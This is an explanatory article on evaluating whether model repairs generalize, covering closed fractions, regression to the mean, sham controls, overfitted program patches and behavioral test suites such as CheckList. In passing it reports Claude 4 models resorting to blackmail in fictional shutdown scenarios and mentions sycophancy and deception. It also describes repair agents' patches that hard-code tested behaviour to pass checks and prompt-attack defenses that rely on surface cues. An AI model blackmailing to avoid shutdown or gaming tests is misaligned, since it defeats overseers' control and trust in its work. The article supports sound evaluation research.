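# Testing whether a model repair generalizes beyond the failures that exposed the problem

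## What a model repair is and what it means for one to generalize

A model repair, or patch, is any change that developers make to a trained machine-learning model, or to the software around it, to remove a known failure. For example, an image classifier may label a slide of cancerous tissue benign, or a chatbot may endorse a false statement because the user sounded sure of it. The inputs on which people first notice the failure make up the discovery set. The developers build the repair from examples called the repair data, which often consist of the discovery set plus variants of it. They then run the repaired model on the discovery set again, and it passes.

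Such a pass does not show how the model will behave on untried inputs, which are most of what it will receive in use. A repair generalizes if it also removes the failure on inputs that weren't used to build or choose it, without damaging behavior that was already correct. Researchers developed much of the vocabulary for this while studying image classifiers, but recent work mostly concerns language models.

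### Kinds of repair

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The most direct repair changes some of those weights. *AIREPAIR* (2022), a platform for comparing repair tools, lists methods that avoid retraining by passing the output layer to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. However, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that changing even one weight can alter a network's output across its whole range of inputs.

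Developers can instead add training examples. They can add the failing inputs, with corrected outputs, to the original training set and train again, or they can fine-tune the existing model, which means continuing to train it on a small new set. Fine-tuning takes less computation and does not require the original data. Its main risk is that the network reaches high accuracy on the failing inputs but loses some of what it had learned before, which *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls drawdown.

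Reweighting keeps the training examples but changes how much each kind counts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduces an agent (a language model that carries out a long task by itself) that repairs other models. Before each training run, the agent sets the proportions of harmful queries, harmless queries that resemble them, and ordinary training conversations. Deleting examples that taught the model something wrong is an extreme form of reweighting, because it gives them a weight of zero.

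Further alignment training continues the stage of training that shapes a language model's behavior, such as its honesty or its refusal of dangerous requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise such training for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief). Alignment training overlaps with adding examples, but it need not include the failing inputs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced misconduct in Anthropic's Claude models partly by training them on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well.

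The remaining option leaves the weights alone and adds something around the model: an instruction in the prompt, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a fixed procedure that calls the model several times. For classifiers, *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) describes patches with an auxiliary classifier that estimates whether the patch should apply to a given input. Such a patch can fix only the inputs that the auxiliary classifier recognizes. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) orders repairs from least to most invasive: rewritten prompts, surrounding procedures, adjustments to the model's internal computation while it runs, and new weights. Its system tries the less invasive repairs first, and these sometimes help. For example, an instruction to copy words exactly raised a small Nemotron model's accuracy at sorting words from 12.0% to 25.6% on cases that the system had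 not used to find the repair.

The kind of repair affects both how well it generalizes and what it breaks. *Arachne* (2019) compared a targeted search over weights with retraining. Retraining corrected more inputs but also broke more inputs from classes that the repair was not meant to touch, and the same pattern appeared on unseen test images. For sycophancy, Zhang and colleagues found that a model with twenty chosen examples in its prompt still failed on 35% of queries of kinds that the agent had set aside from training, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning. These results don't make one kind of repair the right choice in general, and the same tests of generalization apply to all kinds.

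### Observed and unobserved failures

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, give the clearest formal statement of what a repair should achieve. They start from three sets of cases, each case being an input paired with its correct output:

- F, the observed failures, which users have collected;
- F_U, the unobserved failures, on which the unrepaired model would make the same type of mistake but which nobody has collected;
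- B, the benchmark cases, on which accuracy must stay at a given level.

The developers build the repair from information in F, and it generalizes well if the repaired model is also correct on F_U. The difference between F and F_U matters because F_U can be very large, even infinite. In Tanno and colleagues' example, an image classifier that fails on one picture with a certain level of random noise may fail on every picture with that level, and no collection of failures will include them all. Tanno and colleagues also say that a good method should be efficient, needing only a few observed failures to fix the whole type.

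A model may fail in several ways at once, so the definition divides F by type into non-overlapping groups F(1) to F(M), and divides F_U in the same way. Specificity is the ability to target one type at a time. For example, a hospital may care more about missed tumours than about false alarms, and correcting one can increase the other. Tanno and colleagues treat leaving other behavior alone, which many readers would call specificity, as a separate requirement, the one on B.

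Nobody can test on F_U directly, since by definition nobody has collected it, so Tanno and colleagues used held-out failures as a stand-in. They planted errors in the training labels of two image datasets, swapping similar classes such as cats and dogs, and collected the test images that the resulting models got wrong. They used half of these failures to find the training examples responsible and the other half to check whether removing those examples had fixed the problem. Their method raised accuracy on the second half more than the alternatives did, without reducing accuracy on images the model already classified correctly. But because both halves came from the same planted errors, the check provides evidence about further cases of a known failure and little evidence about failures that take another form. To test for those, evaluators must keep whole groups of failures out of the repair.

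The definition also depends heavily on what "same type" means. *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment* (Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, proposed fine-tuning the model on some failures from one group, then testing it on the rest of that group and on every other group. If the model improves on the rest of the group, the failures in that group are similar. If it improves just as much on another group, the two groups are not really separate types.

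When this procedure was applied to slides of colorectal tissue, grouping the errors by tissue type, as a pathologist might, produced less independent groups than automatically clustering them by the weight changes that would correct them (0.58 against 0.69 on the paper's measure). The automatic method also split the errors on a single tissue into two types, one of them made up of darker, less textured images. The categories people use to describe a model's mistakes may therefore be the wrong ones for predicting how far a repair will generalize.

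For language models, the looser term "failure family" is more practical. It means a group of failing inputs that share a cause or a form. A held-out family is one that the developers use neither in the repair data nor to choose between candidate repairs.

### Closed fraction and generalization gap

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant agrees with false claims when the user claims expertise. A user writes that she is a structural engineer and that concrete hardens by drying out, and the assistant agrees, although concrete hardens through a chemical reaction with water. On the discovery set, which consists of prompts like this one, the assistant endorses the false claim in 40% of its answers. The developers fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant politely corrects self-described experts, and the rate falls to 4%. A colleague then puts similar false claims into documents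 that the user uploads and asks about. The assistant endorsed these claims 30% of the time before the repair and still endorses them 27% of the time.

The closed fraction expresses each result as the share of the original failure rate that the repair removes:

closed fraction = 1 − (failure rate after the repair / failure rate before the repair)

| Where the false claim appears | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Closed fraction |
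|---|---|---|---|
| Message from a self-described expert (discovery set) | 40% | 4% | 0.9 |
| Uploaded document (held-out family) | 30% | 27% | 0.1 |

A closed fraction of 1 means the failure is gone from that set, 0 means nothing changed, and a negative value means the repair made it worse. The generalization gap is the closed fraction on the discovery set minus the closed fraction on held-out families, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

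The term comes from Chen and colleagues. For scores where higher is better, they define it as the improvement over the unrepaired model divided by the gap between that model's score and a perfect score. If the score is 1 minus the failure rate, a perfect score is 1, so the improvement is the drop in the failure rate and the gap is the failure rate before the repair. Dividing the drop by the failure rate before the repair gives the formula above.

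A ratio allows comparison between families that start from different failure rates. A fall from 10% to 1% is only nine percentage points, but it removes 90% of the failure, as does a fall from 40% to 4%. The gap is hard to interpret without the two numbers it is calculated from. A repair that does nothing anywhere has a gap of zero, and a gap of 0.8 could come from a repair that closes 0.5 of the failure on the discovery set and worsens a held-out family by 0.3.

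An ordinary mean can also hide how uneven a repair is. For closed fractions of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.5. Chen and colleagues instead combine closed fractions across benchmarks with the geometric mean, which favors repairs that work on every benchmark over those that work very well on only one. For the same two values it is 0.3, and it falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

### Four targets of generalization

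Whether a repair generalizes depends on what it is supposed to generalize to. There are at least four possibilities, and a repair can generalize to one while failing on the others.

The nearest target is new instances of the same family. In the invented example, these would be other users who claim other professions and make other false claims. Repairs often do well on these. Henn and colleagues fine-tuned their tissue classifier on one failure type at a time, and accuracy on unseen cases of the repaired type rose from zero to between 0.92 and 1.00. Because accuracy started at zero, the final accuracies are also the closed fractions.

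New families with the same cause are harder to reach and harder to define. The uploaded document case is one of these if the assistant's underlying problem is deference to anything that looks authoritative. If the assistant endorses documents for an unrelated reason, the repair missed a different failure, and a closed fraction of 0.1 is unsurprising. Henn and colleagues' procedure cannot determine on its own whether two families share a cause, because it counts two groups as one type when a repair to the first also fixes the second. By that definition, a repair always reaches every family with the same cause. Evaluators need some independent reason to expect a common cause, and they may not have one. Liu and colleagues report a repair that raised a Gemma model's accuracy on held-out cases from an audio benchmark from 43.0% to 60.2%, although none of their proposed explanations for the original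 errors passed its test. The improvement is real, but it gives little basis for predicting which other errors the repair will fix.

The failure may also appear in a new setting. The most important one at present is agentic work, in which a language model calls tools and takes actions over many steps. Suppose the invented assistant is editing a company's code and finds a comment, signed by the lead engineer, that misdescribes what a function does. The assistant has no one in the conversation to agree with, so the failure would show up as a wrong edit. In a real case, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they had tools and faced being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues largely attribute this to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. That training had been sufficient for models that people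 mostly used in chat.

The last target is unchanged behavior everywhere else. When the structural engineer says something true, the assistant should still agree with her. An assistant that over-corrected and contradicted every expert would be useless, but it would still score a perfect 1 on both rows of the table. The closed fraction can't measure this damage because it divides by the original failure rate, which is zero on inputs the model already handled correctly. Evaluators therefore have to count newly broken cases separately, even when the overall result looks good. One of Liu and colleagues' repairs raised chart-reading accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%, a net gain from correcting 45 answers and breaking six that had been right.

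A repair can also cause more errors than it fixes. Henn and colleagues' single-type repairs worked well on the failures they targeted but lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 0.91 to 0.77. Mixing previously correct images into the repair data raised that figure to 0.86 and reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the repaired types, but the repaired classifier still made more mistakes overall than the original.

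## Why a repair looks better on the failures that prompted it

The invented assistant's repair closed 0.9 of the failure on the discovery set and only 0.1 on uploaded documents. A repair can look better on the discovery set for several reasons. The repaired model may have learned features that the inputs in that set happen to share. The search for failures may have reached only some of the inputs that fail. Some inputs may also have failed by chance and would pass on a second run without any repair. Each cause leaves different evidence, and evaluators can test for each one.

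### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature that accompanies the failure in the repair data but has nothing to do with why the answer is wrong. In the invented example, every conversation in the repair data begins with a user naming a profession, and the right response is always to disagree. Fine-tuning could teach the assistant to check the claim, as the developers want, or to disagree with anyone who names a profession. Either habit would give a perfect score on the discovery set.

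*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes this risk for defenses against prompt attacks, such as instructions hidden in text that a user asks the model to process. Developers build these defenses by fine-tuning a model on prompts labelled benign or attack. In many of these datasets, the attacks come late in the prompt, contain particular strings, or concern one of a few topics. The paper's hypothesis is that the defended model rejects any prompt with such a surface feature, even a harmless one.

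To detect whether a repair relies on a surface cue, evaluators have to separate the cue from the failure. They can keep the cue but remove the reason to object, for example by having the structural engineer say something true. If the assistant still contradicts her, it is responding to her profession, which is also over-correction. They can also keep the false claim and remove the profession. If the assistant endorses such claims as often as it did before the repair, the repair depends on the cue. The paper on prompt attacks formalizes the harmless case by requiring that a defended model rarely reject harmless prompts that differ from those in its training data, and that it answer them about as accurately as ordinary harmless prompts.

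Developers can also look for cues before training the repair. They train a simple classifier to predict the right response from only the suspected cue, such as the first sentence of each example. If the classifier does much better than guessing, the repair could rely on the same shortcut. The invented repair data would fail this check because the right response to a user who mentions a profession is always to disagree. Adding conversations in which the expert is right would remove that shortcut, although others might remain.

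### The reach of the search

Every way of finding failures reaches some failing inputs more easily than others. Users report what they notice, testers write the kinds of prompt that occur to them, and automatic searches often produce variants of prompts that have already caused failures. A team that tests the invented assistant only through single chat messages will never find the failure in uploaded documents, however many messages it writes.

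Search bias can remain after the developers have dealt with every surface cue. They could perfectly balance the professions, topics and wording in their chat messages and still have no documents in the repair data. A random half of the discovery set held out for testing would contain no documents either.

Work on difficult test sets shows most clearly how much the searcher matters. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used an algorithm called AFLite to reduce existing datasets to their hardest examples. AFLite trains many weak classifiers on an "adversary" model's internal representations of the examples, then discards the examples that the classifiers usually get right. The study ran AFLite with 18 adversary models on four datasets of English-language questions. Stronger adversaries generally left harder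 examples, but the ranking of the evaluated models changed with the adversary. Part of this instability is noise, since the models' scores on the hardest sets were close together. Even so, a conclusion about which model is better could depend on which model was used to select the questions.

On the two datasets with several human labels per example, people agreed least on the hardest examples. Some of these examples may be ambiguous or mislabelled. A discovery set can have the same problem, because a search for disagreements between a model's answers and the labels will find wrong labels as well as wrong answers. Rerunning the model does not expose these cases, so someone has to check the labels before the developers train on them.

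The best test for search bias is a second search that uses a different method and does not start from the first one's results. Evaluators compare the closed fraction on the failures that only the second search found with that on the original failures. They can also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate roughly how many failures both searches missed. Suppose one team finds 40 distinct failures, another finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's failures. If it also found a quarter of all failures, there are about 200, and the two lists together contain only 80 of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. For model failures the estimate will usually be too low, because failures that are easy for everyone to find inflate the overlap.

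### Failures that happened by chance

A language model usually produces text by sampling, which means the software picks each piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities. The same prompt can therefore fail on one run and pass on the next. The prompts that failed on a single run include some that nearly always fail and some that usually pass but failed by chance. Most of those that failed by chance will pass on the next run even without a repair, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

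It can be a very large effect. Suppose that evaluators have 10,000 prompts. The model fails on 100 of them with probability 0.9, and these are the persistent failures that the developers would most like to repair. On each of the other 9,900 it fails with probability 0.02. One run over all the prompts produces, on average,

100 × 0.9 + 9,900 × 0.02 = 90 + 198 = 288 failures.

These 288 prompts become the discovery set. Now someone reruns the same model on them, without any repair. The expected number of failures is

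90 × 0.9 + 198 × 0.02 = 81 + 4 = 85,

which is 29.5% of 288. The failure rate on the discovery set has fallen from 100% to 29.5%, and doing nothing appears to have a closed fraction of about 0.7.

If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, then on average the first run produces Σpᵢ failures, and Σpᵢ² of those prompts fail again on a rerun. The share that fails again is Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ, which equals 1 only when every prompt either always fails or never fails. A repair that does nothing will therefore appear to fix a larger share of the failures when more of them come from prompts that rarely fail.

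Conversely, about 203 of the 9,712 prompts that passed at first fail on a rerun. So the unchanged model appears to have fixed about 203 prompts and broken about 203 others, while its overall failure rate is 2.88% both times. Evaluators who count new failures among earlier passes will overestimate the damage from a repair for the same reason they overestimate its benefit on the discovery set.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) found both effects in real data. It reanalyzed SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares how often an AI agent succeeds with and without a skill, which is a package of instructions for a task. For each of 1,202 comparisons, it set aside one trial with the skill and one without, then used the remaining trials to pick out the comparisons in which the skill seemed to do harm. In those comparisons, the skill lowered success by an average of 56.2 percentage points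 on the trials used for picking, but by 9.9 points on the trials set aside (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). More than four-fifths of the apparent harm was therefore luck, although some of it was probably real, since the interval excludes zero. When the paper instead picked comparisons in which the agent had done well without the skill, an apparent loss of 16.1 points shrank to 0.5 on the trials set aside.

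Choosing among several candidate repairs by their scores also favors repairs that scored well by luck. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) therefore measures the chosen repair's gain on runs that were not used to choose it.

A model's answers can still change between runs when random sampling is turned off. With this setting, called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable continuation, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Gains* by running an unchanged copy of the language model Qwen3-8B on the same 200 mathematics problems twice. Six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Most of these changes came from batching, in which a server processes many requests together. With 64 requests in progress at a time, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between runs. With one request at a time, four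 (2%) still changed.

An image classifier normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, but retraining it can change that output. Even if two training runs differ only in their random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data), the resulting classifiers can give different outputs for borderline images. If developers collect the failures from one training run and repair the classifier by retraining it, the new classifier may get some of those images right just because it came from a different run. The argument about prompts still holds, with pᵢ as the probability that a newly trained classifier fails on image i.

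### Repeated sampling

The simplest control is to run each suspected failure several more times and keep only those that fail repeatedly. The table shows two such rules applied to the 288 prompts from the example. The last two columns describe a new run of the unchanged model, separate from the runs used to select the prompts.

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept | Persistent failures among them | Failure rate on a new run | Apparent closed fraction with no repair |
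|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed once | 288 | 90 | 29.5% | 0.71 |
| Failed once, then failed a rerun | 85 | 81 | 85.9% | 0.14 |
| Failed once, then failed at least 3 of 4 reruns | 85 | 85 | 90.0% | 0.10 |

A single rerun removes most of the problem here. Stricter rules don't remove the remaining 0.10, because even the persistent failures pass one time in ten. To remove it, evaluators should take the "before" failure rate from runs they did not use to select the prompts. In the last row that rate is 90%, so an unchanged model has a closed fraction of zero, as it should.

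Repeated sampling also gives a better measure of how a model performs on each prompt. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers to every problem and recorded the share that were correct. They counted a loss (solved to unsolved) or a gain (unsolved to solved) only if this share moved clearly past one half. On the 200 mathematics problems, the unchanged model then showed one loss and no gains, compared with nine losses and six gains under greedy decoding. On a larger set of 1,163 problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for the model, the verdict changed on 18.9% of problems with greedy decoding and 0.8% with the 128-sample method.

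Confirmation discards rare accidents, but these are real failures too. In the example, they make up 198 of the 288 failures that occur on each run, so a perfect repair of the 100 persistent prompts would reduce total failures by less than a third. Confirmed failures are the right ones for testing whether a repair removes a persistent problem. To find out whether the model fails less often overall, evaluators need a fresh sample of all the prompts, including those that passed before.

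### Sham repairs

Repeated sampling removes luck in the choice of prompts, but a repair can also change results merely by being a change. Fine-tuning on almost anything may make a model's answers shorter or more cautious, for example, which can push borderline prompts from fail to pass. The control for this is a sham repair, which resembles the real one in everything except the part that is supposed to remove the failure. It does the job of the sham operation in a surgical trial. There are several versions, and they control for different things:

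- The unchanged model, run again on the same inputs, shows how much of the improvement comes from sampling.
- The original model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on neutral data, shows how much comes from fine-tuning of any kind.
- A model retrained on the original data from another seed shows how much comes from differences between training runs.

The third version suits repairs that retrain a model from scratch. For a repair that adds an instruction to the prompt, an irrelevant instruction of similar length would serve the same purpose as the neutral data.

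The sham's failure rate then replaces the "before" rate in the closed fraction. Suppose a real repair leaves 10% of the 288 prompts failing. All 288 failed in the run that selected them, so the repair's closed fraction measured against that run is 0.90. In the sham, the unchanged model fails 29.5% of them, so the closed fraction measured against the sham is only 1 − 10/29.5, or 0.66.

Xu and colleagues used the unchanged model in this way to check claims that language models can improve by training on their own answers. One common measure is the share of problems a model never solved before training that it solves at least once afterwards. The unchanged Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts at 25 problems from a difficult mathematics competition. In a second evaluation, still with no training, it solved seven of the 25. Across repeated comparisons of this kind, the unchanged model scored between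 0% and 36%. Two methods of training on the model's own answers scored between 17% and 36%, so this measure could not distinguish them from no training. Training on a stronger model's answers scored between 55% and 67%, well above the unchanged model's range.

Training also damaged abilities the model already had. On the set of 1,163 problems, the trained models failed between 88 and 106 that the original had solved. In the sham comparison, the unchanged model failed about eight under matching conditions, which confirms that the damage was a real effect of training.

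One sham run is not enough, because it is also noisy. Each of the seven phantom gains came from a single correct answer in 128 attempts, so requiring two correct answers seemed to eliminate them. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison across 110 pairs of evaluations of the unchanged model, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems, and on 13.6% for the worst pair. The repetitions required no extra evaluations, since every experiment in the study had begun by evaluating the same unchanged model. A laboratory that tests several repairs to one model will usually have spare baselines too.

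The real repair needs repeating for the same reason. For one of the self-training methods, the number of problems lost per problem gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training seeds. A developer who trained only once could have concluded that the method did more good than harm, or the opposite.

A sham can also expose a faulty statistical test. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests a release gate, a set of checks that every new version of an agent must pass, on data in which nothing had changed. A test that counted every conversation turn separately raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the trials. Turns from the same user are not independent, and a few heavy users could shift the overall rate. The same mistake is easy to make with discovery sets, which often contain many variants of one prompt. After a repair, passes on twenty paraphrases of one prompt are much weaker evidence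 than passes on twenty unrelated prompts.

### Failures tied to one model

A discovery set consists of one model's failures, so it is harder for that model than for others of similar ability. This matters when the repair replaces the model or when the model is compared with a different one. Phang and colleagues measured the effect in two ways.

In some of the AFLite experiments, the evaluated model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the general-purpose network that developers then fine-tune. On examples selected by such an adversary, no model rose in the ranking, and all fell several places except the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom. The evaluated copies were fine-tuned separately, so the bias did not depend on one particular training run.

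The other evidence comes from ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool a specific model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. For each item, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned a range of models on older, ordinary data and tested them on these two rounds. Most scored at about chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, so making it guess at random would raise its score on these rounds without repairing anything.

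The evidence from human-written sets is thin, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because few such datasets exist and only two of the models they tested had served as targets. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. This implies that a sham retrained from the same pretrained model will share many of the original failures, while a model with a different origin will avoid some of them even if it is no better overall. If a repair includes a move to a new pretrained model, evaluators should collect failures from the new model too and test both models on both sets, because testing only on the old model's failures favors the new one.

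### Overfitting in automatic program repair

Software engineers had already encountered this problem in automatic program repair, where a tool edits a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Many early studies used the same tests to judge whether the edit, or patch, was correct. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) instead used one set of tests to build each patch and another to judge it.

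The study used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment's description and one that came mostly from KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The study ran two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests and passed at least one. GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given for 59.9% of these versions, and TrpAutoRepair did so for 57.1%.

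The median patch from each tool passed only 75.0% of the other suite. The means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair's patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed, and GenProg's helped little. These small programs behave much less randomly than a language model, so the shortfall mainly reflects patches that fit their tests too closely.

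One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, but it returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg repaired it using the six generated tests. Only one of them had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. The resulting patch returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first.

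| Input | Correct median | Original program | Patched program | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | no answer | 1 | generated (used for the repair) |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 | instructor's (held out) |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | instructor's (held out) |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | instructor's (held out) |

The patch passes all the generated tests, for a closed fraction of 1. Failures on the instructor's seven tests rise from one to two, for a closed fraction of −1. This is a small example of a surface cue, and the generated tests covered too little to catch it. Another GenProg run on the same program, with the same tests, produced a patch that returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. That patch passes every test in both suites, so the generated tests could not distinguish it from the bad one.

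Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest edit that still worked did not reduce overfitting, and combining the patches from up to 20 runs by majority vote gave no meaningful improvement when the tools had used the instructor's tests. Better tests did help. Patches did better on the held-out suite when they were built from more of the instructor's tests, and patches built from the instructor's tests generalized much better than patches built from the generated ones. The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed the generated tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools. The study used beginners' programs of about 20 lines, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger software.

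The problem persists in modern tools, which use language models to repair large projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a patch counts as resolving an issue if it passes the project's tests. In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues checked those tests by making slightly wrong versions of the correct patches. For 77% of the issues, at least one wrong version passed every test. They then generated new tests that the correct patch passes and a wrong version fails, and kept 1,014 of them, covering 211 issues.

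With the new tests, the share of issues resolved by each of the ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. That is 21 to 45 patches per agent, or roughly 5% to 12% of those that had originally passed. The true share of wrong patches could be higher, because more than half of the issues received no new tests. Stricter tests might also reject correct patches that differ from the official one, so Li and colleagues examined 66 of the rejected patches by hand. They found one case ambiguous and the other rejections justified.

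The main weakness in the original tests was that they tried too few inputs, which was true for 43 of 77 sampled issues. Developers tend to write tests for the symptom in the bug report, and an agent can pass them by fixing only that symptom. In one case from the web framework Django, the correct patch changed how one function formats text and updated a second function that reads the result. An agent's patch changed only the first function but passed because no test ran the two together.

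Reading the patches gives a second estimate that does not depend on any test suite. In *EVIACT*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a repair agent and had two people independently examine 100 of its passing patches, 25 from each of four benchmarks. They judged 78 correct and 12 overfitted, and could not decide about the other 10. Each benchmark had between two and four overfitted patches (8% to 16%), too small a difference to tell us much about which benchmark is worse. Some of the overfitted patches hard-coded the behavior the tests checked. Others weakened the program's logic or handled only the branch the tests exercised.

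This kind of audit is possible because a reviewer can read the code of the patched median program and spot the faulty rule without running it. The equivalent rule in a fine-tuned model, such as "disagree with anyone who names a profession", would be spread over many weights that nobody can read in the same way. Evaluators of model repairs therefore depend much more on how the model behaves on inputs that the repair did not use.

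## Behavioral test suites such as CheckList

A behavioral test suite groups small tests by functionality, the specific behavior that each test checks, such as handling a negated positive statement. Evaluators look only at the model's inputs and outputs. A suite gives a pass rate for each functionality, rather than the single accuracy figure of an ordinary test set, so evaluators can see which behaviors a repair changed.

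In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this approach from software engineering and built a tool for it called CheckList. Most later suites for language tasks follow its design.

### Building a suite

CheckList starts with a grid. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, negation, tolerance of typos, and understanding the order of events. The columns are three types of test. For each cell, the people writing the suite ask what the model should do. A cell may hold several tests or none.

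Test writers can fill a cell in two ways. The first is to turn a sentence into a template with slots, so that "I didn't love the food" becomes "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". The tool then fills the slots with every combination of words from a list for each slot. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things would give 1,000 test cases. The second is to perturb real inputs, for example by changing the city named in a customer's message to an airline. Perturbations are harder to program, but many work on unlabelled text.

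The three types of test have different conditions for passing, which *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) states formally. In the table, f(x) is the model's output for input x, y is the correct output, x₀ is an original input, and x₁, x₂ and so on are altered versions of x₀. The last column gives a test of each type for the invented assistant that defers to experts.

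| Type of test | Pass condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | f(x) = y | A self-described structural engineer says that concrete hardens by drying out. The assistant must not endorse the claim. |
| Invariance | f(xᵢ) = f(x₀) for every altered version | Change "structural engineer" to "baker" in the same message. The assistant's verdict on the claim must stay the same. |
| Directional expectation | f(xᵢ) differs from f(x₀) only in the permitted direction, for every altered version | Add a textbook sentence saying that concrete hardens by reacting with water. The assistant must not become more likely to endorse the claim. |

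The conditions need some tolerance in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. For an assistant that samples its answers, evaluators should compare rates over several runs of each version.

Invariance tests don't require a known correct answer, so a model can pass them by being consistently wrong. An assistant that endorses the concrete claim from both the engineer and the baker passes the test in the table. If the claim were true, an over-corrected assistant that contradicted both would also pass. Evaluators therefore need minimum functionality tests alongside the other two types.

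*PARROT* (2025) uses an invariance design to test for almost the same failure as the invented one. It asks a model 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a confident false claim attributed to an expert, such as an experienced physician. There are 13 templates, one for each subject area. Multiple choice makes the model's answer easy to read, whereas free-form answers need a grader, which is often another language model. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) warns that such graders have biases, including a preference for longer answers, and recommends combining them with human review, fixed rules and repeated runs.

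### What CheckList found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment-analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in late 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. All three services failed at least 90% of cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which they should have rated positive or neutral. Changing a place name altered 20.8% of the Google service's predictions. BERT was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in a standard benchmark, yet it failed 84.8% of cases like the plane example, where the negation comes at the end.

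These models are long out of date, but Microsoft's experience still shows that benchmarks built from past failures can leave large gaps. Its team had already gone through many rounds of finding and fixing bugs in the service, adding new examples to its benchmarks after each round. It also had a separate benchmark for negation. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about.

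Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a controlled study with 18 people who had experience in language processing. Each spent two hours, including instructions, testing a BERT model that judged whether two questions were duplicates. One third had no extra help, one third received the list of capabilities, and one third received both the list and the template tools. The table gives averages per person. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and the last row gives the number they considered at least worth investigating and fixing.

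| | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Adding templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40, but participants found less than one additional bug each on average, a difference too small to trust with six people in each group. This suggests that testing a repair on more kinds of behavior is more useful than testing it on more variants of the same kind.

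### Harmless near misses

A suite that contains only failures can't detect over-correction. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for models that detect hate speech. It has 3,728 short texts that test 29 functionalities. Eighteen of these cover ways of expressing hate, and the other 11 cover harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die, or a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

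Röttger and colleagues chose the functionalities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. Five trained annotators labelled every case. The researchers tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases that each classified correctly. The last column shows calculated scores for a hypothetical model that labels everything hateful.

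| | BERT, dataset 1 | BERT, dataset 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja | Labels everything hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 | 0 |
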